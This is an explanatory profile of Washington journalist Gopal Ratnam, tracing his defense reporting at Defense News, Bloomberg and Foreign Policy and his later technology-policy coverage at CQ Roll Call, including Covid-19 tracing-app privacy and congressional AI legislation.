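# Gopal Ratnam: career as a defense and technology policy journalist

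## Who is Gopal Ratnam, and what did he report on before CQ Roll Call?

Gopal Ratnam is a journalist in Washington, DC, who writes about technology policy and national security. His Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Gopal Ratnam*, describes him as an independent journalist. He was previously a senior writer at CQ Roll Call, a news organization that covers Congress. Before that, he reported on defense and national security for Defense News, Bloomberg News and Foreign Policy.

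The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, still has an outdated biography online that calls Ratnam a senior staff writer for CQ and Roll Call. The description was once accurate, as an undated Roll Call staff list includes him among six senior writers. Roll Call's *Masthead* of September 2026 lists three senior writers and doesn't name him in any role.

### CQ, Roll Call and how a beat works

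CQ, short for Congressional Quarterly, dates from 1945. Despite the name, it publishes a daily news report and a weekly magazine, both about how legislation is developed and who influences it. It is sold by subscription, and The Drum's *The Economist sells CQ Roll Call to Fiscalnote* (2018) describes its market as government and political professionals.

Sid Yudain founded Roll Call in 1955 with nearly the opposite idea. He wanted stories about the people on Capitol Hill, and recalled that the only news coming out of Congress at the time concerned legislation, "which bored me." The site now carries plenty of legislative news alongside the politics and personalities. Roll Call's *About* lists its readers as congressional offices, federal agencies, corporations, associations, law and lobbying firms, the media and academia. This readership overlaps a good deal with CQ's. The main difference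 is that CQ's subscribers need to follow particular bills, while Roll Call also serves people who want general news about Congress.

CQ and Roll Call share one newsroom. In August 2018 FiscalNote, a Washington company that makes software for tracking legislation, completed its $180 million purchase of the business from The Economist Group, as Roll Call (2018) reported. FiscalNote combined the journalism with its own analytics and tools for managing policy issues, and it still owns both titles.

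A beat is the subject or institution that an editor assigns to a reporter. Roll Call's policy coverage has separate categories for defense, energy and environment, fintech, health care, technology and transportation, which are beats by subject. CQ Roll Call also has reporters for congressional committees and for the House and Senate floors, which are beats by place. Editors can also divide a beat into narrower assignments. In an older CQ Roll Call staff guide, the politics beat included Senate and House elections, campaigns, fundraising and promising candidates, and one staff writer on that beat covered House races.

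For a policy reporter, the two kinds of beat overlap. A defense reporter has to know the Pentagon, the committees that authorize its programs and those that fund them, because any of them can change a weapons program. Covering the arms trade adds the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, which oversee weapons exports, according to *Reporter Gould departing Politico* (Roush, 2026). Joe Gould, the reporter in that piece, had earlier covered land warfare, the Pentagon and Capitol Hill for Defense News.

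Early in his career, Ratnam changed outlets several times but stayed close to the same subject. A reporter who covers a beat for years builds up sources and background knowledge that remain useful at other outlets.

### Defense News, Bloomberg News, Foreign Policy and the Council on Foreign Relations

Ratnam has a graduate degree in journalism from American University in Washington, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, which gives no year. Adweek's report on his hiring by CQ Roll Call lists his four earlier posts in order, but without dates. The report drew on a staff memo by Steve Komarow, then CQ Roll Call's vice president and news director.

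The earliest of the four jobs was as a reporter at Defense News, a trade publication. A former managing editor there, on a page titled *Editor*, describes it as an international news organization covering the global defense industry and military purchases of weapons and equipment. Its products have included a monthly newsletter on military training and simulation systems and a weekly newsletter in Arabic, which suggests a specialized, international readership.

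Adweek does not give Ratnam's beat at Defense News, but the career of Paul McLeary, who covered the Pentagon for the paper, offers some indication of what work there could involve. Just Security's *Paul McLeary* describes him covering Pentagon spending and the defense industry, accompanying Army and Marine Corps units in Iraq and Afghanistan, and attending international arms shows. Ratnam's assignments may have been narrower or different.

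He next worked at Bloomberg News, the financial news service. Adweek calls him a national security reporter there, while the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung calls him a Pentagon reporter. Both titles could be accurate, since a Pentagon reporter would normally write about national security, and he may also have changed assignments while he was there. "Pentagon reporter" is more informative because it identifies the department he covered. Much of Bloomberg's audience works in finance, and Pentagon budgets and contracts matter to those readers partly because they affect the companies that supply the military.

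Sources again differ on his title at Foreign Policy, a magazine and website about international affairs. Adweek calls him a senior writer and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung calls him a reporter, which is probably a looser description of the same job. Its Situation Report newsletter had a daily circulation of 150,000 readers in the foreign policy and national security community, according to Defense One's *Author Archive* for Gordon Lubold, who wrote on national security for the magazine. Foreign Policy focused less on procurement itself than Defense News did, and more on what governments do with military power.

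Ratnam's last post before CQ Roll Call was as a contributing writer, usually a regular contributor who is not on staff, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research and membership organization. Only Adweek mentions this post, and it doesn't say what he wrote about. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung and Tech Policy Press both leave it out, perhaps because it was short or part-time. Adweek's list is still decent evidence because it draws on a memo from the employer that had just hired him. Komarow also told his staff that Ratnam was "already a well-known name in Washington defense circles." Managers tend to be generous when they introduce a new colleague, but it would have been odd to tell Washington reporters this if few of them had heard of him.

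The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's biography of Ratnam has the best summary of what he covered over these years. According to the biography, he reported from more than 20 countries and covered the war in Afghanistan, US national security policies, the international arms trade and Fortune 500 companies. It does not link any of these subjects to an employer. The arms trade fits Defense News best. The Fortune 500 work could have been for Bloomberg or Defense News, since the biggest American weapons makers are Fortune 500 companies too.

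It is unclear whether Ratnam covered the war in Afghanistan from the country or followed its strategy, troop levels and costs from Washington. A Pentagon reporter might well do both. He may also have spent little time in some of the 20 countries, because reporters on this beat often travel with the defense secretary and may stay only a day or two at each stop. Neither the foundation nor Adweek names an individual story, weapons program or contractor from this period. Their descriptions are enough to conclude that he spent these years covering the military, its wars and its suppliers, but not to judge how good his reporting was or which stories mattered most.

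## What did he cover at CQ Roll Call, and what does he do now?

According to Adweek, CQ Roll Call hired Ratnam to cover homeland security and write the defense newsletter, not to write about technology. Both assignments were related to his earlier work as a Pentagon reporter. It isn't clear what year he started.

At some point he moved to the technology beat. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung biography, written while he was at CQ Roll Call, describes his subject as US policy and legislation on "a wide variety of modern technologies." It doesn't date the move, so his articles are a better guide to the timing. Three of them have both a date and his name, two written for the foundation in 2020 and one for CQ Roll Call in 2024. These are a tiny share of what a staff reporter writes in several years, so they support only limited conclusions.

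None of the sources gives a reason for Ratnam's move from defense to technology. Cybersecurity would be a natural link between the two. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect federal computer networks and the Pentagon runs its own cyber operations, so a reporter covering either one would probably write about hacking. Ratnam may well have done so, but there is no good evidence that it led him to technology. None of the three articles is about cybersecurity, and the two from 2020 are about phone apps, health data and privacy.

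### Covid-19 tracking and the missing privacy law

The earliest of the three articles is the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Lack of privacy law complicates US debate over Covid-19 tracking*, which Ratnam's author page there dates to April 14, 2020. State governments and app developers were then building systems to detect outbreaks and find people who had been near someone with the virus. Ratnam wrote about the problems of doing this in a country without a comprehensive federal privacy law. Congress had been working on one for more than a year.

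The two senators he quoted on the use of data had fairly similar views. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought big data could do a lot to contain the virus but wanted to know whether the data was anonymous enough to keep anyone from re-identifying individuals. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accepted that companies might share some information with the government, provided they did so openly and law enforcement could never use it.

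Ratnam covered a sharper dispute over a Politico report that Jared Kushner, a senior adviser to President Trump, was talking to technology companies about a national surveillance system. Democratic lawmakers, including Senators Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Kushner to object to the secrecy and ask what the system would mean for Americans' health privacy. Ratnam quoted their letter but nobody from the White House.

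Ratnam tried to work out what Kushner had in mind. William Staples, a sociologist who directs a surveillance research center at the University of Kansas, told him that health experts use "surveillance" to mean tracking a disease, which often confuses people outside the field. Ratnam thought Kushner's plan was probably close to a proposal Duke University had just published. Under that proposal, hospitals, doctors and health departments would pool data, with support from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to identify people with symptoms and monitor those most at risk.

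The article is strongest on how the tracking would work. It describes Private Kit, an app from a consortium led by Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor. An infected person could opt in to 28 days of tracking, and a doctor or state health official would then remove anything that identified the patient. The patient's phone would broadcast the location trail over Bluetooth, and other people's phones would check whether they had come close to it. Data from healthy users would never leave their phones. Apple and Google had just announced that they were working together on tools for such Bluetooth apps.

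Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Ratnam that location data from cell towers is too imprecise to show that two people were close together, that GPS is better, and that Bluetooth is probably the most accurate. Nojeim was comfortable with aggregate data, such as whether people in an area were staying home, but more worried about data on individuals. Staples wanted to know whether governments would still be using the technology "two or six years after a crisis," perhaps for something else.

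Perhaps the most interesting source is Graham Dufault of The App Association, an industry group, because companies often treat privacy laws as a burden. Dufault thought an American version of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, could have reassured people about what apps did with their data. Developers could already use the GDPR as a guide, but they had more trouble with California's new privacy act because the state was still writing the rules. Nobody in the article argues against a federal law, which is a weakness because an opponent might have explained why Congress hadn't passed one.

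Ratnam returned to the subject after the presidential election in *Covid-19 tracing apps may see renewed push under Joe Biden*, which the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published on November 18, 2020. States had developed their tracing apps separately. He thought Biden's promised national effort against the virus might include promoting them more widely, but no national app followed.

A day before the second article, Roll Call's *COVID-19 tracking apps may get a boost from Biden’s task force* (2020) covered the same subject. The two pieces open with almost identical wording about skyrocketing case counts, hospitalizations and deaths. This suggests that Ratnam wrote both, although no byline confirms it. If he did, he had already changed beats and was covering technology for CQ Roll Call by late 2020.

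### AI and privacy in Congress

Ratnam's one confirmed CQ Roll Call story, *Congress' tech plate is full, with little time at the table*, is about how little Congress was likely to get done on AI, data privacy and children's online safety. Roll Call published it on April 16, 2024, when the House and Senate would soon have fewer than 50 days in session together before the November election. More than a dozen states had already passed data privacy laws, and several had passed or were considering laws on AI.

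Ratnam interviewed Linda Moore, the chief executive of TechNet, an industry group whose members include top executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. She didn't expect Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law that year, but thought it might take a narrower step, such as restricting AI deepfakes in elections or fully funding the National AI Research Resource, a government-led project to give more people access to the resources needed for AI development.

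TechNet's members had a lot at stake in any broad AI law, so Moore wasn't a neutral observer, but Ratnam's reporting from Congress supported Moore's view. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held closed-door briefings in 2023 to build a consensus on broad legislation, but still hadn't indicated when he would propose any. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Republican and Democrat leading a new House task force on AI, didn't plan to write a single catchall bill.

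Moore's forecast has held up well and was, if anything, too optimistic. The Center Square reported in 2026 that no federal AI framework had made it out of committee in either chamber, even though the White House had proposed a blueprint in March. Of the narrower bills, one to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue had passed the Senate in January. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* still listed another, against deceptive AI content about federal candidates, as only introduced.

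Privacy legislation looked more promising when Ratnam was writing, because Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the two committees responsible, had just agreed on a draft law. Ratnam cautioned that it didn't yet have widespread support in either chamber. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

Ratnam also wrote that state laws were increasing the pressure for national policies. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation. Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call, in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, that the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it from a budget bill.

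Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* covered SB 1047, the best-known state AI bill of 2024. The story would fit Ratnam's beat, but it isn't confirmed that he wrote it. The bill would have made AI developers liable for catastrophic harms. Eight California Democrats in the US House opposed it, arguing that methods for reducing AI risks were still in their infancy and that the bill largely ignored existing problems such as deepfakes. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored it, said that voluntary promises from companies aren't enforceable. Newsom later signed a replacement, which has taken effect, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

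### Leaving CQ Roll Call

Ratnam left CQ Roll Call between April 2024 and December 2025. Roll Call's April 2024 online masthead still listed him as a senior writer. By late December 2025, Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit site about technology and democracy, was calling him an independent journalist.

Mollenkamp's story on AI bills, published in Roll Call on October 9, 2025, might suggest that Ratnam had left by then. This is weak evidence, because AI is a big enough subject for two reporters and Ratnam could have been working on something else. Mollenkamp isn't on the April 2024 masthead, so she probably joined after that, but she didn't necessarily replace him.

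His departure wasn't unusual for the newsroom. Nine of the 21 staff writers on the April 2024 masthead were missing from the Roll Call masthead of May 2026. It isn't clear whether Ratnam chose to leave.

Ratnam's contributor page at Tech Policy Press suggests he has written for the site at least once. It isn't clear what he has published since leaving CQ Roll Call.
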